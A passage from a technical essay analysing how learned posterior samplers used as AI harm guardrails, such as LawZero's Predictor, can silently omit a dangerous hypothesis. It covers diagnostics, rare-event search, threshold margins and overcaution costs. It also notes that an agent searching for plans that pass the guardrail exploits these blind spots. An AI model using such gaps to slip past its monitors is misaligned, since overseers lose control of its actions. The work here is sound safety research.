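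The centres of the two peaks are only two rearrangements apart, but the tree between them is so improbable that no chain visited it, and chains had to take long detours. In one run of 100 million steps, Whidden and Matsen observed four crossings. When they added chains that sampled flattened versions of the posterior, they observed more than 4,000 crossings in about 12 million steps. They conclude that two runs, the usual number, are too few for a reliable comparison.

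Discrete hypotheses complicate the comparison. A causal graph with 15 variables has 210 yes-or-no parameters, one for each possible arrow, and *The Traceplot Thickens* (2024) explains that standard diagnostics work poorly with so many. People sometimes track the posterior value of each sampled graph instead, but this fails if different modes have similar values. Whidden and Matsen address this with a version of R̂ based on the number of rearrangements between trees.

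*The MCMC convergence graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, 2026) describes a diagnostic that computes R̂ for every pair of chains and links the pairs that agree, so that chains exploring the same mode form a group. With eight chains on a target with two modes, the method correctly produced two groups. However, a group's size does not estimate its mode's probability. In one test, half the data came from each of two lines, but the chains split six to two.

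This method can reveal a mode only if some chain visits it. If each chain has a 1 percent chance of ending up near K, eight chains all miss it 92 percent of the time. It takes 473 chains for a 95 percent chance that at least two find it. The second chain matters because, when chains far outnumber groups, Gu and colleagues treat a chain that agrees with no other as more likely to be noise. Before following that advice, a developer should examine the hypotheses the isolated chain found, since one might be K.

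### Pooling hypotheses from several samplers

A developer can pool the hypotheses that different methods find, rather than only checking whether the methods agree. Candidates might come from several trained samplers, Markov chains, and hill-climbing searches that start from random hypotheses. The developer computes prior times likelihood for each candidate, then compares the ratios between candidates with the same ratios under the sampler's own probabilities.

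This would work as a discrete version of the three-step check. Xu uses curvature to turn the height of a peak into a mass, but a single graph or program already has a mass, equal to its prior times its likelihood. For a cluster of similar hypotheses, the developer can add up the masses of its members. Xu doesn't test this version, and the sum would be too low if the search found only part of a cluster.

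Its main weakness is that different methods can have the same gaps. If five samplers each had an independent 50 percent chance of losing K, all five would lose it only about 3 percent of the time. But samplers trained with the same objective on the same representation may all lose K for the same reason, even if they start from different random weights. Methods that work differently should share fewer gaps, although a prior that wrongly makes K negligible affects them all.

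Hill climbing can also fail for the version of K whose two statements are plausible only together. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no choices and a search reaches K only if it starts there or one change away. Only 21 of about a million hypotheses meet that condition, so about one restart in 50,000 succeeds, and a 95 percent chance of finding K takes about 150,000 restarts. With 40 choices, about one restart in 27 billion succeeds.

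### Good–Turing estimates

The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of the hypotheses absent from a sample without requiring anyone to find them. It is the share of draws whose value appears exactly once. If many hypotheses have turned up only once, probably many more have not turned up at all. "Missing" has a different sense here, since it refers to the probability of everything absent from a finite sample, under the distribution that produced the sample.

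If the draws come from the learned sampler, Good–Turing estimates the probability under q of hypotheses not yet drawn, and K has almost no probability under q. A thousand draws from a sampler without K would contain A and B many times each, so the estimate would be zero even though K is missing.

Drawing from the exact posterior would not solve the problem at the plant either. In 100 such draws, K has a 37 percent chance of never appearing. The missing probability is then 0.01, but the estimate is zero because no hypothesis has appeared exactly once. K also has a 37 percent chance of appearing exactly once, which makes the estimate 0.01 although nothing is missing. The estimate is therefore wrong in about three quarters of cases, even though it is nearly right on average.

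It works better when many rare hypotheses share the missing probability, because their errors tend to average out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) collects bounds on the missing mass. With n independent draws, the probability that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n). By this bound, it takes about 30,000 draws to keep the excess below 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, and about 3 million to keep it below 0.001.

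The estimate also depends on what counts as the same hypothesis. In two of Whidden and Matsen's data sets, no tree appeared twice in the long reference runs, so a Good–Turing estimate would put the missing probability at 100 percent. Much of this happened because some species had identical genetic sequences, so the data couldn't determine how to arrange them in the tree. In one data set, nine identical sequences multiplied the number of equally good trees by about two million. A sampler that writes hypotheses as text could cause the same problem by wording one theory in many ways, so a developer should group hypotheses that make the same predictions before making the estimate.

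Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator of the missing mass can achieve a small relative error for every distribution. They construct pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples while their missing masses differ by a factor of 1.4. Any estimator must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one.

*On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler proof. Good–Turing does become accurate in relative terms as the sample grows if the probabilities of rarer items shrink slowly enough, roughly as a power of their rank. A developer relying on this would have to know how the posterior behaves among hypotheses that nobody has yet drawn.

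## Searching for hypotheses that predict harm

Omitting a hypothesis that predicts no harm has little effect on a guardrail, so a developer looking for omissions can focus on hypotheses that predict harm from the proposed action. At the water plant, this focus makes K easier to notice once it has been drawn, and sometimes makes it easier to draw.

### The harm-tilted target

To aim at harm, multiply each hypothesis's posterior probability by the harm probability h that it predicts, then rescale the products so that they add up to one:

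t(H) = p(H) × h(H) ÷ Σ p(H′) × h(H′)

This harm-tilted target is the posterior conditioned on the action causing harm. In his 2024 post, Bengio proposes sampling from it to imitate how a person can suddenly think of a plausible worst case and hesitate.

The denominator is the averaging guardrail's estimate, which is 0.005135 at the plant. Tilting therefore multiplies each hypothesis's share by its predicted harm divided by this estimate. For K, this factor is 0.5/0.005135, or about 97, so its share rises from 1 percent to 97 percent, and a single draw from the tilted target would almost always be K. A falls from 90 percent to 1.8 percent and B from 9 percent to 0.9 percent.

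K would keep most of the tilted mass even if its posterior were much lower. Let r again be the average harm under the other hypotheses. If omitting K changes the averaging guardrail's verdict, the full average exceeds C, and the other hypotheses contribute at most r of it. K's share of the tilted mass is then at least 1 − r/C, which is 86 percent at the plant. This bound weakens as r approaches C, because a small contribution from K is then enough to change the verdict.

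### Training a harm sampler

A GFlowNet can learn the tilted target if its reward is the prior times the likelihood times h. Its normalizer is then the average harm times Z, the main sampler's normalizer, so dividing it by Z gives the guardrail's estimate.

Goliński, Wood and Rainforth (2019), in *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration*, developed this two-sampler approach for estimating the posterior average of any known function. With harm as the function, the harm sampler draws hypotheses, and each draw gets the weight

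prior × likelihood × h ÷ the harm sampler's probability

The average weight estimates the numerator of the guardrail's average. Draws from the main sampler, weighted the same way but without h, estimate Z. If both samplers are perfect, one draw from each gives the exact answer. Sampling from the exact posterior instead takes about 9,400 draws to bring the standard error at the plant to 10 percent of the average. The usual importance-sampling method, which uses the same draws for both estimates, needs at least 370 draws for the same precision, even with the best possible distribution.

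If only the main sampler has lost K, the estimate of Z is 1 percent too low, so the two-sampler estimate of harm is 1 percent too high. This is also the safer direction for an error.

One network can serve many actions if it takes the action as an input along with the data. To train it, Goliński and colleagues minimize forward KL on simulated pairs of hypotheses and data, weighting each pair by h. If few hypotheses predict harm, most pairs have almost no weight, so Goliński and colleagues recommend drawing hypotheses in proportion to the prior times h instead.

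Suppose K has a prior of 1/1,024, and that hypotheses predicting a 50 percent chance of harm, including K, make up 1 percent of the prior, while the rest predict a 0.01 percent chance. Drawing training examples in proportion to prior times h then makes K about one example in ten, instead of the one in a thousand expected when drawing from the prior alone.

They tested the method on the probability that an unknown quantity lies far out in the tail of a bell curve. Draws from a sampler trained only on the posterior typically contained no point in the tail, so its estimate was typically zero. In one dimension, the two-sampler method needed about a thousandth as many draws as the best possible single-distribution method. In five dimensions it no longer beat that theoretical limit but was still far better than sampling from the learned posterior. In a simulated decision about cancer treatment,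 two draws from each of its samplers were as accurate as about 10,000 from a posterior sampler. These problems have few dimensions and smooth targets, so they don't test whether a harm sampler can find an isolated hypothesis like K.

Once the harm sampler has found K, the developer can add K to the main sampler's replay buffer with the ordinary reward, which is K's prior times its likelihood. Trajectory balance then raises the main sampler's probability for K to 0.01 and no further. The main sampler will also include K when the guardrail evaluates other actions.

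### Inheriting the omission

Building the harm sampler from the main one is risky, whether by reweighting the main sampler's draws or by copying its weights and training further. For example, if the main sampler gives K a probability of one in a million, multiplying the sampler's probabilities by h and rescaling gives a very different result from tilting the exact posterior.

| Hypothesis | Exact posterior, tilted | Main sampler, tilted |
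|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8% | 66.4% |
| B | 0.9% | 33.2% |
| K | 97.4% | 0.4% |
| Average harm | 0.005135 | 0.000137 |

Tilting raises K's probability by a factor of about 3,600, but K starts out so improbable that it remains rare. Even the 0.4 percent figure assumes unlimited draws. A batch of 100,000 draws will probably not include K, in which case K's share is zero whatever weights the developer uses.

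A copied network starts with the same one-in-a-million probability for K. If it trains on its own samples, it will learn the tilted proportions of A and B long before it draws K. Its effective sample size will then be perfect even though it has missed K.

Starting from random weights removes the bias against K but does not make K easy to find. With 20 yes-or-no choices, a uniform sampler still draws K only about once in a million tries. Weighting the draws by harm helps if few hypotheses predict it. Suppose only the 1,000 hypotheses in which a component is shared with the dosing system predict much harm, and they have equal priors. About 3,000 draws in proportion to prior times h then have a 95 percent chance of including K. Comparing those draws with the data rules out the other 999 hypotheses. If a million hypotheses predict disaster, the same chance of including K requires about 3 million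 draws.

A harm sampler can also drop modes of its own target, but for a guardrail that averages harm, the loss is proportional to the dropped mode's share of the tilted mass. A mode with 1 percent of that mass contributes only 1 percent of the average harm.

### Far-fetched disasters

Searching for harm also leads to absurd hypotheses. Suppose there are a million far-fetched hypotheses under which the new software certainly causes a disaster, each with a posterior of 10⁻¹². Together they should add only 0.000001 to the average. If the search relies on a network that gives each of them 10⁻⁸, they add 0.01, twice as much as K, and make up two thirds of the harm sampler's draws. A guardrail with this error would block even a harmless action, such as repainting the fence, if the hypothesis space contains enough far-fetched hypotheses under which that action causes a disaster.

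To prevent this, the developer has to compute prior times likelihood exactly for each hypothesis the search finds, instead of using the network's estimate. Z is unknown, but the sum of these products over all hypotheses found so far cannot exceed it, so dividing each product by that sum gives an upper limit on the hypothesis's posterior probability. With only A and B in the sum, K's limit is 0.0101, close to its true posterior probability of 0.01. The developer also has to check the harm predictions, because a search for high h will pick out hypotheses for which a learned harm predictor overestimates harm.

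Tempering involves a similar trade-off. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for a cautious theory by sampling at a low or gradually falling temperature. A low temperature raises the tilted probabilities to a power above 1, which concentrates the search on the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm. With a power of 2, K has 99.96 percent of the mass, but this only helps if the search can already reach K.

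A power of 0.5 makes it easier to move between distant hypotheses and leaves K with 81 percent of the probability. Adding the million far-fetched hypotheses cuts K's share to 6.5 percent, even if their posterior probabilities are exact. Llorente, Martino and Delgado (2025), in *Target-aware Bayesian inference via generalized thermodynamic integration*, use a path of tempered posteriors to estimate the average of a function chosen in advance. Here that function would be harm.

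### Hypotheses people have already proposed

Bengio suggests making the sampler consider every theory in the human record, such as those in the scientific literature. The network would have to write its hypotheses in a form that people can translate to and from natural language. The data would rule out the bad theories. He argues that the sampler could then miss only theories that humans also miss, and that if any plausible human theory predicts harm, the guardrail would predict it too. A prior based on length would also favour recorded theories, because citing a paper takes fewer bits than spelling out a new theory.

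Training the network on the literature does not ensure this, because a network trained on text about K can still give it a probability of one in a million. Someone has to translate each recorded theory without changing what it implies about harm, compute its prior times likelihood, and correct the network where necessary. Bengio describes the resulting guarantees as approximate.

The literature also consists mostly of partial theories. One paper may explain how faults spread through shared components, and a wiring diagram may show that this plant has such a component, even though nobody has written down K. A million recorded pieces can form about 500 billion pairs, so including every piece falls far short of including every combination. The prior also helps less with combinations. Citing one of a million entries takes about 20 bits, so citing two takes about 40, which divides the prior by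 about a trillion.

A developer can find some of these combinations by asking people or language models how an action could go wrong. An engineer who has worked on the dosing system might mention the shared component right away. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the cautious "stories" people tell themselves before a risky decision. They list bounds based on such partial explanations as an open problem.

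A story such as "The software shares a component with the dosing system" has no likelihood by itself, because it does not assign a probability to most of the plant's data. Its posterior is the sum of the posteriors of all complete hypotheses that contain it. A developer could add the story to A, change whatever conflicts with it, and compute prior times likelihood for the resulting hypothesis. This gives a lower limit on the story's total, since it counts only one of the hypotheses that contain the story.

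Counting how often people or models propose a story can't replace this calculation. A language model may bring up a famous accident in every answer and never mention K. Different people or models can also miss the same stories, as samplers do. Ten engineers may all miss K if they rely on the same outdated diagram. If the sampler is a fine-tuned language model, the original model may miss the same stories as the sampler.

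### Methods for rare events

Statisticians have long had methods for estimating the probability of events too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. Recent research applies them to language models, where the rare event is a particular output. These researchers want to measure the model's own distribution, which they can draw from freely, whereas a guardrail's developer can draw from q but needs probabilities under p. A perfect rare-event method applied to the plant's sampler would correctly estimate the average harm under q as 0.000137, and the guardrail would approve the software.

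The methods are still useful for finding K. If q gives K a probability of one in a million, a rare-event search can find K in far fewer than a million draws. Multiplying K's prior by its likelihood then shows that q should have given K a much higher probability.

**Importance sampling** estimates a rare event best when it draws from the original distribution restricted to that event. The harm-tilted target is the equivalent when harm is a probability instead of a yes or no. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from a modified model that produces harmful answers more often. They mix in the original model so that every answer it can give remains possible, which limits the importance weights. On tests of misuse and misalignment, their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer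 samples. For a guardrail, mixing in the main sampler would keep A and B covered but would hardly help with K.

**The cross-entropy method** improves the sampling distribution in rounds. Each round draws samples, weights them by how much they contribute to the event, and fits the next distribution to the weighted samples. If the first round at the plant contains only A and B, the next distribution gives them 67 and 33 percent, and later rounds leave those percentages unchanged. Angell and colleagues use the method only to choose three settings, and they draw their initial samples from a random mix of settings, which makes an early collapse less likely.

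**Splitting** reaches a rare event through less rare intermediate stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stages have been passed. The method copies the samples that pass a stage, discards the others, and continues from the copies. At the plant, predicted harm works poorly for defining the stages, because no values lie between B's 0.0005 and K's 0.5.

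Splitting may work better while the sampler is still building hypotheses. Suppose the sampler introduces the shared component once in 1,000 tries, and then completes K once in every 1,000 hypotheses that contain it. Out of 10,000 partial hypotheses, about ten contain the shared component. If the developer spends half of the budget on copies of these ten, about five of the 5,000 copies become K. With 10,000 ordinary draws, the chance of producing K even once is only 1 percent. Each copy has a weight of 0.0000002, so the five add up to the correct estimate of q, one in a million.

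Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, split partial answers in this way. They prove that any grouping of the partial answers gives an estimate that is correct on average, although a bad grouping makes it less precise. In one test, a small story-writing model had about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of continuing a prompt with toxic text. Over 40 runs, grouping by the model's internal activations at first and by toxicity score later gave an average estimate within 1 percent of the reference value. The estimates varied between runs by more than the probability itself, but the method still needed only about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision. Grouping by toxicity score throughout needed about 2.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling, probably because early fragments rarely look toxic.

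They also found a weakness in methods that target one definition of harm. After sampling, they broadened the definition of toxicity, which made the event almost seven times as likely. Estimates from two methods with specialised sampling distributions had been within 8 percent of the reference value but were now about 60 percent too low. Estimates from splitting with activation-based grouping stayed within about 2 percent because its samples still came from the original model. Similarly, a harm sampler trained on poisonings could miss hypotheses that predict fires.

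### What the language-model studies found

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set an early benchmark. They gave random inputs to transformers with one, two and four layers and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. They used tokens whose probabilities, measured with about 4 billion samples, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could call the model only about 65,000 times.

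Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that produced the token. Two other methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated into its tail, so they could give a positive estimate without finding any such input. Importance sampling did best overall, but Wu and Hilton warn that it is likely to fail when examples are hard to find, as K is.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports less favourable results on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples, so its estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers, which turned zeros into positive numbers. A guardrail could not use this adjustment because the answers would not be known.

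Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to internal activations. It was more accurate than the better extrapolation method when they penalized over- and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates more heavily, extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. A guardrail's developer would probably prefer overestimates, but extrapolation gives no hypothesis to check or to add to the training data. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) also avoids searching for examples, by calculating averages from a network's weights, but it covers only randomly initialized networks.

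*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ by training a copy of a language model to produce the rare event more often. Its main tests measured the probability that a chosen token would appear anywhere in the output. Across 60 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 95 percent of the estimates for a typical event were within a factor of 15 of the true value, using 128 samples per estimate. For events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. In the same paper's comparison, the Markov chain method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. Searching for a hypothesis with a q of one in a million is therefore feasible with the best current methods, at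 least when the developer can describe the target.

Yang and colleagues guided training with a signal that directly rewarded the chosen token. They warn that if the signal ranks part of the event too low, training may drop that part, and effective sample size cannot reveal the loss. The gains also shrank for more complex events. After accounting for training, the largest gain was 35-fold when three tokens had to appear in a set order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. K resembles these combined events, and a developer who doesn't suspect the shared component has no signal that specifically rewards it.

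*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates instead of searching. It measures how likely each query in a test set is to produce an unwanted behaviour, then forecasts the highest probability among up to 1,000 times as many queries. This works because the largest values grow predictably with the number of queries. A developer could try to extrapolate the harm predicted by sampled hypotheses in the same way, but a sample containing only A and B shows no trend that leads to K's prediction of 0.5.

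### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no dangerous hypothesis is reassuring only to the extent that it would probably have found one if it existed. Bengio mentions a stronger option, which his collaborator David Dalrymple planned to explore, in which a neural network could construct a proof that no hypothesis's posterior multiplied by its harm exceeds the threshold. A branch-and-bound proof would divide the hypotheses into groups and discard each group whose largest possible product is too small. For an averaging guardrail, the proof would also have to bound the sum of these products, since many small ones can together exceed the threshold.

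Such a proof is easier if it only has to bound the predicted harm, rather than certify the whole posterior. Hypotheses that predict a harm probability of at most 0.0005 together add at most 0.0005 to the average, however many of them the sampler has dropped. With C at 0.001, the proof only has to show that all the hypotheses that predict more harm together add at most another 0.0005. It still has to cover the ones nobody has thought of, by showing either that they fit the data badly or that their total prior is small enough.

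## Setting the guardrail threshold when hypotheses may be missing

If a guardrail compares the sampler's estimate directly with C, the developer is assuming that the sampler has missed no important hypotheses. Once training and checking are finished, the developer can drop that assumption by adding an allowance for missing hypotheses to the estimate. A larger allowance makes the guardrail reject more safe actions.

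### The missing-mass correction

The sampler's estimate falls short of the exact average harm by at most the harm-weighted missing mass M_h, which cannot exceed M. Rearranged, this gives

exact average harm ≤ sampler's estimate + M_h ≤ sampler's estimate + M

An averaging guardrail can therefore approve an action if the estimate plus a reliable upper limit on M is no higher than C. At the water plant, the sampler without K estimates 0.000136 and C is 0.001, so the developer must show that M is below about 0.00086. The real M is 0.01, so a sound test should fail to show this.

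One such test takes independent draws from the exact posterior and checks whether the sampler covers each one. If the uncovered hypotheses had a total probability of 0.00086, there would be a 5 percent chance that about 3,500 draws all missed them. So if the sampler covers all 3,500 draws, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the total uncovered probability is small enough. If the sampler were missing K, about 35 of the draws would be K, so the test would almost certainly detect the omission.

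The definition of "covered" must allow for small errors, because any real sampler gives many hypotheses slightly too little probability. Suppose a hypothesis counts as covered if p is at most 1.1 times q. The exact average harm is then at most 1.1 times the estimate plus the uncovered mass, and the plant still needs about 3,500 draws. Since p is unknown, the developer can use the upper limit on p obtained by comparing a hypothesis with all those found so far. This limit can overstate p/q but not understate it, so the developer won't count an uncovered hypothesis as covered.

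A sampler with an uncovered mass of 1 in 10,000 is safe to use here, but it would fail the test about 30 percent of the time. A test that allows one uncovered draw would fail such a sampler less often, but it needs about 5,500 draws.

Exact draws are also hard to obtain for real data. With simulated data, 3,500 exact draws bound the uncovered mass averaged over the simulated data sets, but not the uncovered mass for the plant's own records. If the sampler missed 8.6 percent of the posterior on one data set in a hundred and nothing on the others, the average would still be only 0.00086. Markov chain draws can use the real records, but they are not independent and may also miss K.

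### Stricter thresholds and longer deployments

If C is one in a million, M has to be below one in a million even when the estimate is zero. This takes about 3 million draws without a miss, or 6 million if the estimate is half of C.

A developer might want such a low C because risks accumulate. A thousand actions that each carry an independent risk of 0.001 cause harm with a probability of 63 percent. Keeping the total near 0.001 by limiting each action separately requires a C of about one in a million. But missing hypotheses can add at most M to the risk of the whole series, so the developer needs to count M only once:

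exact risk of the series ≤ sum of the estimates + M

If the estimates for a fixed list of 1,000 actions add up to 0.0001, the total including M stays under 0.001 as long as M is below 0.0009. Showing that M is below 0.0009 takes about 3,300 draws instead of 3 million.

A limit on M applies to every plan, including one that an agent finds by searching for the guardrail's weaknesses. The developer could instead bound M_h for a single action and ignore uncovered draws that predict no harm from it, but the result would apply only to that action. Clearing 1,000 plans this way, with a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing any of them, takes about 11,500 draws, and whoever chooses the plans must do so before seeing the draws.

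The correction doesn't work for the cautious guardrail, because the guardrail's estimate can jump from 0.0005 to 0.5 when one hypothesis appears. The developer can instead show that no missing hypothesis is probable enough to count as plausible. If A has 90 percent of the posterior, any plausible hypothesis must have a posterior of at least 0.9 × α. With α at 0.01, about 330 covered draws are enough to rule out a missing plausible hypothesis. A 95 percent guarantee when the true theory has a ten-bit description requires an α of 0.00005, which raises the number of draws to about 67,000.

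### What caution costs in safe actions

Suppose the agent at the plant proposes 1,000 plans. The sampler estimates a harm probability of 0.00001 for each of 700 routine plans, 0.000136 for each of 250 software changes and 0.0006 for each of 40 larger changes. These estimates are correct. The other ten plans share a component with the dosing system. The sampler also estimates 0.000136 for each of these, but their exact harm probability is 0.005135.

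| Response | Dangerous plans approved | Safe plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the estimate with C | 10 | 0 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 990 |
| Add a margin of 0.0005 | 10 | 40 |
| Add a margin of 0.00087 | 0 | 290 |
| Add a margin of 0.01, the true M | 0 | 990 |
| Search more and find K | 0 | 0 |
| Search more and miss K | 10 | 0 |
| Add a second sampler that includes K but raises 30 false alarms | 0 | 30 |

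The ten dangerous plans have the same estimate as 250 software changes, so any margin that blocks the ten also blocks the 250. When the best available limit on M exceeds C, adding it to the estimates blocks everything. A developer who can't show that M is below 0.001 therefore has to reject every plan, raise C, or find better evidence.

If more searching finds K, K enters the average with its proper weight, and the developer doesn't have to reject safe plans to guard against missing it. Searching takes time, though, which delays the safe plans too. If the search doesn't find K, the developer still has the original estimate and can lower the margin only if the search would probably have found K.

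If a developer has several samplers and only one includes K, averaging their estimates blocks the dangerous plans with up to five samplers, but not with six. Using the highest estimate blocks them with any number of samplers. However, if each sampler independently raises false alarms on 3 percent of safe plans, using the highest of ten estimates rejects 26 percent of safe plans. The developer can instead pool the samplers' hypotheses and compute prior times likelihood for each, which removes false alarms caused by implausible hypotheses.

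Using several samplers doesn't protect against a hypothesis that all of them miss. *AI Safety* (2026), which describes a wider system of safeguards around AI, recommends supplementing LawZero's predictor with varied and partly independent controls. At the plant, one such control could be a sensor that stops the pumps when the water's chemistry changes. It would work even if every sampler had missed K.

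Refusing to act can also cause harm. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. If the plant's old software has a security flaw with a 0.002 probability of leading to a poisoning, rejecting a patch with a risk of 0.0005 makes the plant less safe. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an open problem in their 2024 work on harm bounds. They consider it a plausible approach to have a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. This could help with the 250 software changes if the mentor had made similar ones safely, but it couldn't show that a new kind of action is safe.

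### LawZero's safety case

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the safety case by Bengio and colleagues that LawZero released in mid-2026, describes a network called the Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. It is trained to match the exact posterior given a fixed data set. The Predictor can answer directly or with the help of an Explainer, a trained model that proposes relevant statements, such as "the software shares a component with the dosing system". With the Explainer, the Predictor estimates how likely those statements are and what each would imply, and the system averages over the possibilities.

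The Explainer resembles a learned posterior sampler, but it doesn't need to get the frequencies right. Once it mentions the shared component, the Predictor can supply the 1 percent probability. If the Explainer never mentions it, the Predictor may still account for the danger in its answers, provided it learned about the danger during training.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call these two parts the estimator and the generator in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview. They argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because it can evaluate any misleading argument that the generator produces. This doesn't help when the generator leaves an argument out. The estimator can reject a false claim that the software is safe, but it can't assess the shared component separately if nobody asks about it.

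The Explainer narrows this gap because, when a question involves somebody's claim, it must include the truth of that claim among its statements. For example, if the question comes with an engineer's memo about the shared component, the Predictor has to consider whether the memo is correct. This requirement does not cover dangers that nobody has described.

The guardrail blocks an answer or action if, compared with abstaining, it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a preset limit. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Suppose keeping the old software carries a 0.0001 probability of harm. Installing the new software then raises the log-odds by 3.94 if the Predictor takes K into account and by 0.31 if it doesn't. With a limit of 1, the guardrail blocks the installation only if the Predictor takes K into account.

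Because this rule is relative, it can require a much smaller M than a fixed threshold. A limit of 1 allows a harm probability of about 0.00027 here, so M would have to be below 0.00014, which takes about 22,000 covered draws. The rule also assumes that abstaining is the conservative choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a cautious default action. They also warn that many individually acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk, so developers must check or assume that the whole deployment is safe even with the exact posterior.

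**Accuracy on typical questions.** Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on typical deployment questions, and deduce that confident errors become rare. For a tolerance ρ, an error counts as confident if the Predictor's probability is within ρ/2 of zero while the exact one is above ρ, and similarly near 1. The omission of K counts when ρ is 0.001, because the Predictor's probability is 0.000136 and the exact one is 0.005135. It doesn't count when ρ is 0.01, because the exact probability is then below ρ. A developer who tests this property should therefore choose ρ to match the guardrail's threshold.

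Bengio and colleagues suggest wider confidence intervals in safety-critical uses to account for the rare questions on which confident errors may remain. If an agent searches for plans that pass the guardrail, the questions its search produces are part of the deployment, so the assumption must hold for them too. That is much harder to ensure because nobody knows during training what those questions will be.

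**Training on safety questions.** Another requirement is that questions about harm make up a non-negligible share of training. This helps, but it sets no minimum for any particular kind of harm question. If 10 percent of training questions concern harm and one in 100,000 of those involves a shared component, a developer can meet the requirement even though only one training question in a million is about harm involving a shared component.

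### How one omission can cause many errors

The safety case includes a theorem that bounds the probability of training a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ E × R

A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen amount compared with always abstaining. R is the highest share of dangerous Predictors, at any loss level, among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss. E is the most that training can multiply that share at any loss level. The share after training is therefore at most R × E. If R were one in a billion and E were 1,000, this bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither R nor E can be computed directly in practice.

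Their argument that harmful errors rarely fit together by chance supports a small R, and the lack of any reward for the effects of answers supports a small E. The theorem does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes from limited data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety case, calls these "one-off honest mistakes" and describes the argument as based on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

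The following objection is an inference from the definitions in the safety case, not a published criticism. A Predictor that loses K makes a single unintentional error that lowers its harm estimates for every plan that shares a component with the dosing system, much like the chatbot guardrail that overlooks a harmful style of reply. The definition of a dangerous Predictor does not mention intent, so a Predictor that lacks K can meet it. Whether dangerous Predictors are rare then depends on how often networks lose K, and the number of resulting errors is weak evidence of that.

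An appendix to the safety case says the rarity argument could fail if the harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, in which Predictors can differ widely with almost no change in training loss. Dangerous Predictors may then be common. Omitting an improbable hypothesis is an error of this kind. Even if training could compare the Predictor's answer with the exact posterior, omitting K would add only 0.014 nats of forward KL on each affected question. If one training question in 1,000 were affected, the average loss would rise by 0.000014 nats. Predictors with and without K would have almost the same loss, so the share without K could be 1 percent or 50 percent.

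E may not be small either, because a mode-seeking objective tends to lose improbable hypotheses as it fits the probable ones. The objective doesn't reward consequences, which removes one reason for training to produce dangerous Predictors, but training can still produce them by losing these hypotheses.

A simpler case shows that a single defect can cause many errors together. A Predictor that answers 50 percent to every question gives the same estimate for acting and abstaining, so the guardrail approves everything. In the chatbot example from the safety case, it would approve all 10,000 critical replies. Untrained networks may well behave roughly like this, which would make R large if the chatbot does harm when unchecked. Bengio and colleagues answer this well with another bound in the appendix, which weights each loss level by the probability that training ends there. A trained network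 should rarely end up with a loss as high as that of a Predictor that answers 50 percent to everything. This bound doesn't help with K, because omitting K barely changes the loss.

Bengio and colleagues' best reply to the objection about K is probably that training has many chances to correct a widespread error. The objective must be minimized only at the exact posterior, so an omission that distorts 10,000 answers adds to the loss on all of them. They also expect a systematic misreading to conflict with paraphrases, logical consequences and other evidence. Where uncertainty remains, they want the Predictor to express it, which would make the guardrail more cautious. They recommend margins and abstention when the approximation error is large.

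This reply is convincing when training regularly includes K or data that only K explains well. But the exact posterior is too hard to compute, so training relies on the data and on whether the network's probabilities agree with one another. A network without K can pass these checks, just as a GFlowNet without K can have zero loss on every trajectory it draws. A margin also requires an estimate of the approximation error, which again requires bounding M. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as future work, adjusting the threshold with a separate estimator of errors in the guardrail's risk estimates. That estimator would have to detect omissions that the Predictor's own answers don't reveal.

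Another result does not depend on rarity. As computing power grows, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the guarded system approaches the safety of one that uses the exact posterior. This guarantee is more relevant to a missing hypothesis, but it holds only in the limit and doesn't specify how much training is enough to ensure that K has appeared.

They suggest testing the rarity claim by training many networks and looking for dangerous ones with similar losses. A developer could do this on a small problem with a planted harmful hypothesis. If 20 of 100 trained networks had low losses but omitted the planted hypothesis, dangerous Predictors would not be rare at that loss.

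### Criticism of the harm bounds

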